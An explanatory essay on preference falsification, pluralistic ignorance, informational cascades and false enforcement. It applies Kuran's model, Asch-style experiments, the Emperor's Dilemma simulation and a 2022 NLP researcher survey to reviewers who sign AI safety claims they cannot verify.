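# Publicly endorsing AI claims one cannot check: preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

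## When a public endorsement hides private doubt

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what the others privately think, typically because they assume that public behaviour reflects private belief. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the first term in 1987, and the second comes from American social psychology of around 1930. Scholars have used the two ideas to explain unexpected revolutions, heavy drinking on campuses and the silence after a confusing lecture. The ideas are also relevant to artificial intelligence, because companies, conferences and governments ask people to vouch for claims about a model's abilities or safety that they often cannot check. Few studies have asked these people about their doubts in a way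 that lets them answer freely, so it is mostly unknown how many privately doubt what they sign.

Suppose a company is about to release a language model, and its safety office asks six reviewers to sign a form that says "This model is safe," with boxes for yes and no. All six have read a forty-page summary of the company's tests, but none can check the claim. They all tick yes. Each tick is an endorsement, a public act that vouches for a claim. Scores, survey answers and published reviews are endorsements too. The company's board has to decide how much weight to give the six endorsements.

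### Why a reviewer cannot check a claim

Sometimes a reviewer cannot check a claim because no method for checking it exists. If the statement on the form covers how the model will behave in situations nobody has thought to test, more skill or time would not help her. Other claims can be tested, but only by someone with different expertise. For example, a lawyer may be reviewing the summary of a trial of whether the model helps people grow a dangerous virus, which a virologist could judge. In other cases, the reviewer has the skill but lacks time or access. She may need two weeks to rerun the tests when the form is due on Friday, and the company may not have let her use the model.

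These obstacles affect how far one reviewer should trust another's signature. A lawyer can reasonably follow a virologist on a virus trial, and a reviewer without access to a model can reasonably follow a colleague who had it for a month. But when no method exists for checking a claim, no reviewer is better placed to judge it, and a colleague's confidence is only as reliable as the guess behind it. Admitting "I didn't understand chapter four" is also probably more embarrassing than saying "Nobody knows how to test this", because it reflects on the speaker rather than on the state of the science, and people will go to some trouble to avoid saying it.

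### Kuran's two terms

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) describes it as the position the person would take in a secret ballot.

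The 1989 paper is about revolutions, and about why the fall of the Shah of Iran surprised even the Ayatollah Khomeini, but its account of the individual's choice carries over to a committee. A person who privately stands at x and publicly takes position y gets

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

where R is the value of the reputation that comes with y, and N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as the distance between x and y grows. Put refusing to sign at 0 and signing at 1, and let S be the share of reviewers whom the person expects to sign. Signing is then worth F(S) + N(x), and refusing is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x). F and f are the reputational rewards on the two sides, and each rises with the number of people on its side. It follows that each reviewer has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before she will.

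A reviewer who is sure that the AI model is dangerous stands near 0 and loses a lot of self-respect by signing. One who has no idea stands near one half, where N(x) and N(1 − x) are equal and reputation alone decides. This stretches Kuran's model somewhat, since his citizens have preferences about governments and the reviewers have beliefs about a machine. Still, it suggests that people are easiest to pressure when they cannot check what they endorse. In Kuran's model, a person who backs neither side earns no reputation, even if that is their honest position. Kuran calls this assumption an extreme simplification and defends it by pointing to how harshly political parties treat freethinkers. A reviewer who must choose between two boxes on a form is in much the same position.

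Kuran uses the term "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows or understands under the same sort of pressure. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, illustrate both terms with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where buried chemical waste set off a national scare in the late 1970s. Officials who endorse a report of grave danger while aware of data that make the report suspect falsify their knowledge. If they also pretend to approve of a plan to relocate the residents while privately considering it ludicrous, they falsify a preference. The article also covers people who have no contrary view to hide but echo a popular judgement although they are "clueless about its veracity".

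The six reviewers are closest to these last people. "This model is safe" is a statement of fact, and signing it implies that the signer has some basis for it. A reviewer who ticks yes to avoid looking slow misrepresents what she knows, which is knowledge falsification. She may not be misrepresenting what she wants, since she may be eager for the release. A reviewer who thinks the model is safe but would rather the company waited a year falsifies only a preference if he votes for an immediate launch because everyone else has.

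People may hide their doubts even when nobody threatens them. Kuran and Sunstein observe that some join the majority merely to avoid having to explain themselves, because the burden of proof falls on whoever disagrees. Others moderate what they say to guard against disapproval that has not yet appeared and may never come, which is called "reputational insurance". According to Kuran and Sunstein, people also commonly criticise dissenters whose opinions they privately like, or at least do not dislike, a practice called false enforcement. They do not blame people for falsifying either preferences or knowledge. An ignorant person who goes along with a roomful of trained professionals for fear of looking foolish is falsifying knowledge, but they think society will often be better off as a result.

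### Pluralistic ignorance

The social psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023), the term pluralistic ignorance came later, in a 1931 book by Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students about their fraternities. Most white members said privately that they had no objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet most of them consistently voted to keep such applicants out. The members with no objection were the majority but believed that they were a minority, so fear of the majority could still have influenced their votes.

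A group in this condition is confidently wrong about what its members think, rather than unsure. Many members must share the error, so one reviewer misreading her colleagues is not enough.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who also wrote the 2023 review, published a study of campus drinking in 1993. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with the drinking around them than their peers were, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Pluralistic ignorance*. Over one semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they perceived, but the women's did not.

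The reviewers' situation is closer to that of confused students in a lecture hall. The students keep their hands down for fear of asking a stupid question, see no other hands up, and conclude that everybody else has followed. In Miller's phrase, "no one is certain, but everyone is certain that everyone else is certain". In 1987 he and Cathy McFarland tested this with participants who were confused by an assignment and could go to the experimenter for help. Those who admitted that they had stayed away for fear of embarrassment thought the others had stayed away because they were not confused. Miller adds a second mechanism, the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how plainly their feelings show. A worried reviewer assumes that her worry is visible, so when she sees five calm faces round the table, she infers that the other five are calm, while they infer the same about her.

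Preference or knowledge falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance. Suppose the six reviewers admit to one another over lunch that none of them could follow the summary. Each now knows what the others think, but they still sign because the head of the safety office reads the forms. Kuran and Sunstein allow that people can see through the insincerity of public discourse and still be unprepared to resist the pressure behind it.

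Pluralistic ignorance can also arise when nobody is pretending. Two of the six are sincere enthusiasts who talk through the whole meeting, and no one has yet asked the other four what they think. An observer who judges the group by what is said will think it far more convinced than it is. Miller reports that students at Vassar College in 1972 overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and teachers were the most conspicuous. Studies of prisons similarly found that guards and inmates with hard-line views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, and each group came to think itself more hard-line than it was.

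Some of the mathematical literature blurs the distinction between preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) object that earlier simulations measured pluralistic ignorance by counting the agents whose inner and outer opinions differ, and they argue that the definition also requires a misread group norm. Their own model assumes what members believe the norm is. Every group starts out silent, its members take silence to be the norm, and anyone inclined to speak counts as a case. That assumption may be fair for a lecture hall, but it can't replace asking people what they think their group believes.

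### Endorsers who are not hiding anything

A person can vouch for a claim she has never checked and fully believe it. The simplest way this happens is deference, which means sincerely accepting a claim on the word of someone better placed to judge it. Kuran and Sunstein cite Barbara Quimby, a Love Canal resident who wept before the television cameras. She had analysed no water samples, and her fears came entirely from acquaintances and the news. Kuran and Sunstein stress that beliefs acquired this way may be very deeply held. Most beliefs about risk are acquired this way, so a reviewer's inability to check a claim is not evidence that she doubted it.

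Self-persuasion is harder to detect because it closes the gap between public and private belief. If a reviewer signs an endorsement with misgivings in March, defends it in April and believes it by June, a secret ballot in June would find no hidden doubt. This may have partly happened to the male students in the drinking study. Kuran and Sunstein describe it happening to whole societies, where people keep quiet about their doubts in one period and the doubts no longer exist in the next. A simulation by Lütz and Wardil shows a similar effect. In it, 484 agents meet in groups of 20, where each agent either acts on its own inclination or copies the others, and sometimes adopts its outward behaviour as its inner state. When copying is very frequent, pluralistic ignorance disappears, because hardly any agents act on an inclination to speak and eventually none has one. The resulting agreement is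 genuine, but it is produced by the copying.

Lying for gain is another separate case. A reviewer who owns shares in the company and ticks yes to raise their price deceives the board without yielding to social pressure. The secret ballot helps to distinguish this from yielding to pressure. If the ballot still decided the release, the shareholder would tick yes, whereas a reviewer who had only wanted to avoid disapproval could tick no. The distinction is not always so clear, since a person can lose a contract because of disapproval, and Kuran counts rewards and punishments of every sort as part of reputation in his model.

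### The informational cascade, with numbers

In an informational cascade, people sincerely follow earlier choices because those choices seem more informative than their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. The reviewers can serve as a small example.

None of the reviewers can check the claim, but each forms a hunch from the summary, and a hunch is right two times in three. Before anyone reads the summary, safe and unsafe are equally likely. Two reviewers have already signed, each on her own hunch and without consulting the other. The third reviewer's hunch is "unsafe", and she knows how the first two made their decisions.

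She can start with odds of 1 to 1 that the model is safe. A hunch of "safe" is twice as likely if the model is safe (2/3) as if it is unsafe (1/3), so each colleague's signature doubles the odds, and two signatures bring them to 4 to 1. Her own hunch that it is unsafe halves them to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3 that the model is safe. If the form asks which answer is more likely, she should tick yes, and she would do the same in a secret ballot.

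The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have signed whatever her hunch was, so he learns nothing from her signature. He is in the same position she was and also signs regardless of his own hunch, as do the fifth and sixth reviewers. The board receives six endorsements based on only two reviewers' hunches.

If the model is unsafe, the two early reviewers are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and then all six sign. If each reviewer had reported only her own hunch, all six would have endorsed an unsafe model just once in 729 times. A board that treats the signatures as six separate hunches will put the odds that the model is safe at 64 to 1, or about 98%, when the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

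The example depends on a generous reading of the form. Few people would call a model safe on a probability of 2/3, and a reviewer who wanted 95% would refuse to tick the form at every step. If the form had read "I have examined the evidence and find the model safe", the third reviewer would have sincerely stated her conclusion by ticking it but misled readers about its basis, because the evidence she examined herself pointed the other way.

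Kuran and Sunstein don't consider it irrational to join a cascade, but they note that the resulting consensus can be fragile because it rests on so little information. They also think that purely informational cascades are rare. In one of their illustrations, two people sound the alarm about Love Canal, a third is unconvinced but joins in so as not to seem stupid or callous, and a fourth, who doesn't know the third is pretending, becomes sincerely alarmed. The same can happen with the form. If the third reviewer signs out of fear and the fourth believes she signed on a favourable hunch, his endorsement is honest but rests partly on her pretence, because he starts from odds of 8 to 1 when he is entitled to only 4 to 1.

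### Three measurements

To show that a group is endorsing what it privately doubts, and that its members misread one another, a researcher has to find out what people say publicly, what they say privately, and what they think the others believe. The invented numbers below illustrate how these combinations differ among the six reviewers.

| Situation | Publicly say yes | Would say yes in secret | Average guess at how many would say yes in secret |
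|---|---|---|---|
| They hide doubts and take the other signatures at face value | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| They hide doubts and know that the others do too | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Two enthusiasts talk, and nobody has asked the other four | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| They defer, follow a cascade or have persuaded themselves | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Public statements alone cannot distinguish the first, second and fourth rows. A secret ballot distinguishes the fourth from the first and second, but not those two from each other. Katz's fraternity survey from around 1930 is still a good model because he had all three measurements: the votes, the members' private answers and their beliefs about one another.

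The private measurement is the easiest to get wrong. A private opinion here is what a person would say if no one could link the answer to them, and many remarks that seem candid do not meet that standard. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and plays it up to reporters, but believes neither version. A reviewer who tells a friend that the form was nonsense may likewise be saying what the friend wants to hear. The measurement must also allow the answer "I do not know". A secret ballot with the same two boxes would force undecided reviewers to invent an opinion, which the researcher would then count as a hidden one.

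Asking people whether they have ever pretended to hold a view is a poor substitute for comparing their public statements with their private opinions. In confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, described by Econlib, 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. Because this figure covers a student's whole time at university, it can't be used to measure how far any particular public statement departed from private opinion. The question also didn't cover what students thought their classmates believed.

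For that third measurement, the relevant comparison is between the average guess and the true figure. People tend to assume that others resemble them, so reviewers who would sign in secret will usually guess higher than those who would not, and Miller points out that this can be true whether or not the group is mistaken. Even all three numbers together don't distinguish the cases in the last row of the table. Telling deference from a cascade, or either from self-persuasion, also requires asking what each reviewer had checked before signing, whose judgement she was relying on, and what she thought the week before.

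## Students who praised an unreadable text

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published an experiment in which people had to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but each participant answered after several of Asch's accomplices had all given the same wrong one. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports that participants answered wrongly on 32% of these trials, and that 74% of them did so at least once. People who compared the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

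Asch's participants endorsed claims that they had good reason to doubt. Willer and fellow sociologists ran three experiments with American undergraduates to test whether people in that position would also criticise someone who refused to go along, which is called false enforcement. None of the experiments concerned AI, but two used a text that the students could not understand, which put them in much the same position as a reviewer who can't follow a forty-page safety summary.

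The researchers theorise that the illusion of transparency makes people who have gone along with a group worry that the others can tell, and that criticising a dissenter is an easy way to look like a real believer. This motive is hard to study in ordinary life because real believers criticise dissenters too. The researchers therefore had some participants judge a dissenter anonymously and others in public, and compared the judgements.

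### Two identical wines

Fifty-two students took part in the first experiment, but a computer crash destroyed one student's data. The researchers tried to make the students anxious about their taste. They gave each student a sham art test online and told her she had qualified for a "high art appreciation group". The students then sat in a computer room in groups of six, separated by cardboard dividers. Each thought she was exchanging ratings with the other five, but a program generated all the ratings she saw. The researchers also told the students to expect a face-to-face discussion afterwards, which never took place.

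Each student tasted three cups, A, B and C, of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to C. Seventeen people who had tasted the wines earlier, without a group, rated A and B about equally and both above C. In the experiment, each student gave her grades fifth. The first four simulated tasters gave cup A mostly As and cup B mostly Ds, ranking B below even the cup with vinegar. The sixth taster then gave both cup A and cup B an A.

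Of the 51 students, 27 rated cup B below cup A, 13 rated the two equally and 11 rated B above A. If a grade of A counts as five points, the students rated cup B only 0.43 of a grade lower on average, while the first four simulated tasters had rated it 2.5 grades lower. Both cups held the same wine, yet 11 students rated B higher, so some of the 27 who rated it lower were probably not yielding to anyone.

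In the second part, the students graded one another's ability as wine tasters, again from A to F. Half learned that their grades would be anonymous. The other half learned that everybody would see the grades and that they would go first. They heard this only after rating the wines, so it can't have affected who went along with the majority.

Students who had conformed by rating B below A gave the majority better grades than the dissenter when everyone could see the grades, but gave the dissenter the better grade when grading was anonymous. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both conditions. Whether a student had conformed affected the grades she gave significantly more in public than in private (p < 0.03).

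This comparison is a better test than asking students what they really thought of the wine, because people who have just stated an opinion feel pressure to repeat it to the researcher. If the majority had really convinced the conformists that B was inferior, the conformists should have marked the dissenter down in private too. But each student graded under only one condition, so the comparison suggests that some of the public criticism was insincere but can't show which students were pretending.

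### A page from Sokal's hoax

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately unintelligible article about quantum gravity in the journal *Social Text*, to expose journals that would print it. For their second experiment, Willer and colleagues had 76 students at a large public university read an excerpt from the article on topology and manifolds. They attributed it to "Dr. Robert Nelson", an invented Harvard philosophy professor with a MacArthur "genius grant".

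Sixteen of them graded the text privately. The other 60 graded it fifth, after four simulated students had given it As and Bs. These four had good marks, and each had either taken philosophy or planned to go to graduate school. The simulated dissenter, a first-year student with lower marks and no philosophy, then gave it Cs and Ds. With an A worth four points, the students who graded in public gave an average of 2.73, about a B minus, while those who graded in private gave 1.56, between a C minus and a D plus.

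The 60 students then graded one another's skill at evaluating texts, some publicly and some anonymously. Students who had given the text an A or a B in front of the group graded others who had praised it higher than the dissenter when the grades were public, but about the same when the grades were anonymous.

Students privately favored neither side, which makes this result weaker than the one with the wine, where students who had gone along privately preferred the dissenter. A student who secretly thought the text was nonsense should have preferred the person who said so. Willer and colleagues still count the public criticism of the dissenter as false. They argue that someone who doesn't rate a dissenter lower in private isn't convinced that others should share her view.

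An equal grade has at least two possible explanations. The student may have liked the text and respected a reasonable disagreement, or she may not have known whether it was profound or meaningless, and so couldn't tell who had judged it well. In the second case, she hid her ignorance when she praised the text and marked down the dissenter, which is knowledge falsification. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the grading scale gave students no way to report that they couldn't follow the text.

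Students who had given the text a low grade complicate the explanation further. They had no false praise to cover up, but they preferred the dissenter in private and even more strongly in public. An audience seems to have pushed both groups towards the people who agreed with them. Some of the students who praised the text may therefore have criticised the dissenter to look consistent with the grade they had just given, rather than to prove that they had meant it. Their public grades would still have differed from the ones they would have given in private.

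### Whether criticism looks sincere

False enforcement is useful only if it fools people. In the third experiment, 45 students read the same excerpt and then learned about three people, A, B and C, who had supposedly discussed it in an earlier study. A and B had praised the text, and C had attacked it. Half the students learned that A had then publicly scored B's competence at 8 out of 10 and C's at 3. The other half learned that A had given both 5. A had also rated the text on an anonymous questionnaire before the discussion, and all the students had to guess that rating.

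The students guessed that A's real opinion of the text was, on average, 7.73 out of 10 if A had marked C down and 6.31 if A had not, so A seemed more sincere after punishing the critic. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much their guesses were influenced by a suspicion that A was pretending. The average was 3.65 if A had marked C down and 5.36 otherwise, so marking C down reduced the suspicion but didn't remove it. The students' own opinions of the text had no measurable effect on their guesses.

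The two versions of the story differ in how A treats B as well as C. In the second, A gives only a 5 to B, who had agreed with A about the text. A student might have inferred from that score alone that A's enthusiasm was weak. A version in which A gave B an 8 and said nothing about C would have better isolated the effect of the criticism.

### When the majority was plainly wrong

Before the wine experiment, Willer and colleagues ran a pilot with 18 students. Four simulated tasters gave high marks to a wine with vinegar in it and very low marks to an untainted one. The students gave the untainted wine an average of 3.83 and the vinegar-tainted wine 2.78, much as people did when they tasted the wines alone. Because the majority had no measurable effect, the students had no false praise to cover up by criticising a dissenter.

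The researchers tentatively infer that some uncertainty may be necessary for false enforcement, at least when the pressure is as mild as it was in their laboratory. The evidence is thin, because eighteen people is a very small sample and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the pilot or the main experiment. Asch's participants, who faced the majority in person rather than through a computer, also went along with answers that were plainly wrong, so people may conform even when they are certain if the pressure is strong enough.

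The inference is still plausible, and it explains why claims that people cannot check are particularly relevant here. A student who tastes vinegar has evidence of her own to weigh against the word of four confident strangers, but a student baffled by a page about manifolds can't tell whether the text or her education is at fault. Similarly, a reviewer who can rerun a company's safety test has independent evidence, while one who has only the summary does not.

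### How a few believers can tip a population

The experiments grew out of a computer model that Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) used in *The Emperor's Dilemma* to explore whether a few believers could get a whole population to enforce a norm that nearly everyone privately opposed. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which courtiers and townspeople admire clothes that do not exist because they are afraid of seeming stupid or unfit for office.

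The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers in the norm, and the rest are disbelievers. Each agent has a conviction S, which is 1 for believers and between 0 and 0.38 for disbelievers. At each step, an agent chooses whether to comply with the norm and whether to press its neighbours to do as it does. At the start, all agents follow their own beliefs and none press their neighbours.

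A disbeliever's choices depend on the pressure P from its neighbours, which is the share of them enforcing compliance minus the share enforcing deviance. It complies if

P > S

and it also enforces the norm if

P > S + K

where K is the cost of enforcing, set at 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. Believers always comply. They enforce only when they need to, which is when more than one of their eight neighbours is deviating.

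A disbeliever with a conviction of 0.20 refuses to comply if one neighbour enforces the norm and none enforces deviance, because P is only 0.125. With two enforcers, P is 0.25, so the disbeliever complies but does not pressure others. With three, P is 0.375, which exceeds 0.325, so it starts to enforce a norm it privately opposes. An agent with almost no conviction complies when there is one enforcer and enforces the norm when there are two. A reviewer with no basis for an opinion resembles this last agent, except that the agent weakly opposes the norm.

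If three believers are placed next to one another in a line, the disbelievers on either side of the middle one each have three enforcing neighbours, which is enough to make about two-thirds of all disbelievers enforce the norm. Those who enforce it add to the pressure on the agents around them, and the norm spreads. The believers stop enforcing once their neighbours comply, but the disbelievers keep the norm going.

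The believers' location matters more than their number. A cluster of five believers among 995 disbelievers could bring about almost universal compliance. Five believers scattered at random could not, because a disbeliever rarely met more than one, and one was not enough to make anyone else enforce compliance. Five believers also failed to spread compliance when every agent could see every other, because five enforcers among a thousand agents exert a pressure of only about 0.005. Adding one unshakeable disbeliever for each believer did not stop compliance from spreading out from a cluster.

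Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem. Agents near the cluster see an unrepresentative group and respond to the norm as if it were popular. The researchers also tried replacing some ties between neighbours with ties to random agents elsewhere. Cascades became smaller and rarer once more than about 1% of ties were random, and stopped altogether above 10%. Agents with distant contacts had a more accurate picture of the population. They also shared fewer neighbours, so three enforcers in one place were less likely to pressure the same agent.

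When Centola and colleagues let the agents in their model gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing, the norm collapsed. The converts no longer had anything to prove, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, and in the end about two-thirds of the population refused to comply. In Lütz and Wardil's simulation, by contrast, conversion made the agreement genuine. Neither result is much evidence about people, since each follows from what the modellers assumed converts would do.

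The same is true of false enforcement, which occurs in the model because its authors wrote a rule for it. They present the model as a thought experiment and say they know of no empirical study that clearly favours real pressure to enforce over two other explanations. People might follow the crowd because they think it is right, or they might fear critics who would never speak up. The difference would matter to anyone trying to change the norm. A single open dissenter can show everyone that dissent is safe if the critics are imaginary, as the child does in Andersen's story, but will confirm everyone's fears if conformists really do punish dissent.

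*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated group discussions, each with 20 language-model agents, 16 of which were prompted to privately object to the group's norm. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the objectors did not voice opposition. This is not evidence about people, because the prompts supplied the private beliefs and the study had no human groups for comparison.

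### How much weight the experiments can bear

All three samples were small. If chance split the 27 conformists in the wine study evenly, each grading condition had only about 13. The analysis used 255 grades from only 51 people. The participants were also strangers who were unlikely to meet again, and they had nothing to lose by criticising the dissenter. Willer and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in religious, military or professional groups whose approval people depend on. They also expect false enforcement to be rarer where the enforcer has something to lose, and a reviewer who criticises a colleague by name may make an enemy.

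The gap between public and private grades for the text is a difference between two groups' averages. It doesn't measure how far any one student misrepresented her opinion, because the 16 students who graded privately were different people from the other 60. The private graders also had no audience and had not seen four apparently stronger students praise the text. A student who can't follow a text might sincerely raise her grade after seeing such praise, because the praise is evidence about the text, as in an informational cascade. In earlier research, people rated the same text as better and more intelligible when they thought a renowned Harvard professor had written it. The experiment had no group that saw the four grades and then answered anonymously, which would have shown how much of the gap was sincere deference.

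The grades for the dissenter largely avoid this problem because everyone who gave them had seen the same majority. That makes them better evidence of pretence than the more striking gap between 2.73 and 1.56.

None of the experiments demonstrates pluralistic ignorance in a real group. The researchers invented the majority, so there were no colleagues whose private opinions a student could misjudge. The wine and text studies also didn't measure what students thought the others privately believed. The third experiment asked students to guess a private opinion, but it belonged to a fictitious person in a discussion they had not attended.

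No direct replication of the wine or text study seems to have appeared. Researchers have reproduced the third experiment's result, but they also found an important exception. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point out that audiences often suspect zealous critics of having something to hide. Their examples include the Chinese Cultural Revolution, when students and officials accused one another of disloyalty to Mao. They thought the suspicion might depend on whether anyone had asked the critic for an opinion.

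In an online experiment, 1,083 Americans read a story about six new college students discussing whether to ban alcohol on campus. Five publicly opposed a ban. The organiser then dropped the sixth student's anonymous questionnaire, and everyone saw that he favoured one. Next, the organiser revealed that one of the five had also privately favoured a ban. In some versions, the sixth student hinted that he knew who it was, which made an accusation seem likely. Readers then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely a particular student was to be the secret supporter.

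| Situation in the story | Student who criticised the dissenter | Student who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser asks for opinions, accusation likely | 4.62 | 6.74 |
| Nobody asks, accusation likely | 6.02 | 3.83 |
| Organiser asks for opinions, accusation unlikely | 4.23 | 6.32 |
| Nobody asks, accusation unlikely | 4.49 | 4.26 |

When the organiser asked for opinions, the critic seemed more sincere than a student who called all the opinions equally valid, as in the 2009 result. When nobody had asked and an accusation seemed likely, the critic looked more suspicious than the students who had kept quiet. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue that bystanders can always claim they didn't notice the dissent or didn't think it important, so people wonder why anyone would volunteer to attack it. If an accusation was unlikely, volunteering criticism made little difference.

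In the 2009 experiments, every participant who met the dissenter had to grade him, so the results apply most directly to people who have to give an opinion. Suppose one of six reviewers refuses to sign a form certifying that an AI model is safe. If the head of the safety office asks the others to assess her judgement, criticising her may make them look sincere, and declining may look like sympathy. If nobody asks, a reviewer who criticises her may draw attention to his own doubts, particularly if people already suspect that others have them. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan think that unprompted enforcement is more common, and that people may therefore enforce norms less than the earlier work implies. But their participants only judged characters in a story, so it is still unknown whether people who are hiding doubts foresee this suspicion and keep quiet.

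## Language researchers who misjudged their own field

In 2022, several hundred researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, gave their views on their field's controversies and predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. Their predictions were furthest off about scaling, which means improving a language model by making it larger and training it on more data. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they predicted that 47% would think so.

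*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show what the field thinks now. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues modeled it on a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that received wisdom in a field may reflect what most people think most people think.

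The survey had 480 respondents. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the main NLP venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that condition, so the results come from roughly 5% of the target group.

Respondents marked each statement "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option so that people would take a side even if they leaned only slightly. Respondents who couldn't do so could say that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to answer. Fewer than 20% chose one of these on any question, and the percentages exclude them. Respondents then predicted what share of the field's active authors would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The answers were anonymous, so respondents' own views on the statements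 are a reasonable measure of private opinion.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
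| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 42% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| The field should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

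Two-thirds of the respondents thought that most of their field's published research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than they had predicted. All the respondents had recently helped to write some of that research. Some of those who agreed may have meant that most papers are unsound, and others only that many findings are unimportant or fragile, which is a common complaint about other sciences too.

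### Whether guessing explains the gaps

People who don't know what their colleagues think will tend to predict something near 50%, which would make any lopsided opinion look misjudged. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility. Their scoring method adds to the apparent error because they counted each band of predictions as its midpoint. Even a respondent who knew that hardly anyone believed in scaling was recorded as predicting at least 10%.

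Suppose a share g of the respondents picked a band at random and everyone else picked the correct one. Random picks average 50, so for the scaling question

50g + 10(1 − g) = 47

and g is 0.925. About 92% of the respondents would have to have been guessing at random. If the informed respondents had been one band too high, at 30, the figure would still be 85%.

The same calculation doesn't work for the question about dubious science. The correct band was 60–80%, which scores 70, so any mixture of correct answers and random guesses should average at least 50. The actual average was 48, which is close enough to 50 to have occurred by chance if all 327 had guessed.

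Across the whole survey, though, the respondents did better than random guessers would have. In an earlier version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) grouped them by how confident they were in their predictions. The average error ranged from 18.5 points among the slightly confident to 20.9 among the completely confident. Picking bands at random for all 32 statements would have given an average error of about 29 points, but picking 40–60% every time would have given about 17, lower than any group's. The respondents evidently knew something about their colleagues, but not enough to justify predictions as far from the middle as the ones they made.

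Caution is a more realistic explanation than random guessing, since people who are unsure may move their estimates only part of the way from 50% towards what they suspect. A straight line fitted to the 31 other pairs of figures gives an idea of how much caution to expect. It suggests that a view with 17% support would typically get a prediction of about 30%, though this is a rough estimate because no other view had less than 25% support. Caution would then account for 13 of the 30 points on scaling. A similar line suggests a prediction of 55% for a view with 67% support, which accounts for 12 of the 19 points on dubious science. The remaining 7 points are no larger than the misses on many other questions, but scaling is further from the line than anything else in the survey.

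Caution also can't explain why respondents' estimates of support for some views fell on the wrong side of 50%. A clear majority expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the leading systems of 2030, but respondents predicted, on average, that 42% would. They consistently overestimated the field's support for scale and underestimated its support for theories of language.

Respondents were split on whether language models could understand language and on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined, should be a priority. The predictions were almost exactly right on both questions. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows these issues are controversial. That may be so, but people with no idea what their colleagues thought would also have predicted about 50%.

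### Who answered

The respondents predicted the views of all active authors, but the "actual" figures come only from those who chose to take part. If these volunteers differed from other active authors, some of the predictions may have been more accurate than they look. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the field's main professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and more than three-quarters followed NLP on Twitter.

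If the predicted 47% of the field did agree with the scaling statement, nearly half of the researchers who didn't answer the survey must have agreed with it, compared with about one in six of those who did. A difference that large can't be ruled out, because the respondents were volunteers. Michael and colleagues note that scaling is strongly associated with industry, so a sample with fewer academics might have been more favourable to it. Having fewer Americans might have had the opposite effect, since 61% of Americans but only 31% of Europeans thought that models trained on text could understand language, and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling.

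Michael and colleagues report that 85% of academics and 68% of people in industry wanted the field to draw more on other sciences. Both figures are well above the average prediction of 53%, so having too many academics in the sample can't fully explain the gap.

### What a wrong prediction leaves open

The metasurvey recorded what the respondents thought and what they believed others thought, but not what they had said in public. Researchers who doubted scaling may have regularly said so at conferences, and their colleagues could still have overestimated its popularity.

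Michael and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result on dubious science. Critics of the field's standards may be less likely to speak publicly, or people may hear the critics but think them less representative than they are. Nobody conceals anything in the second case. Even in the first, social pressure would explain only some of the silence, because a critic may keep quiet simply because she has other things to do.

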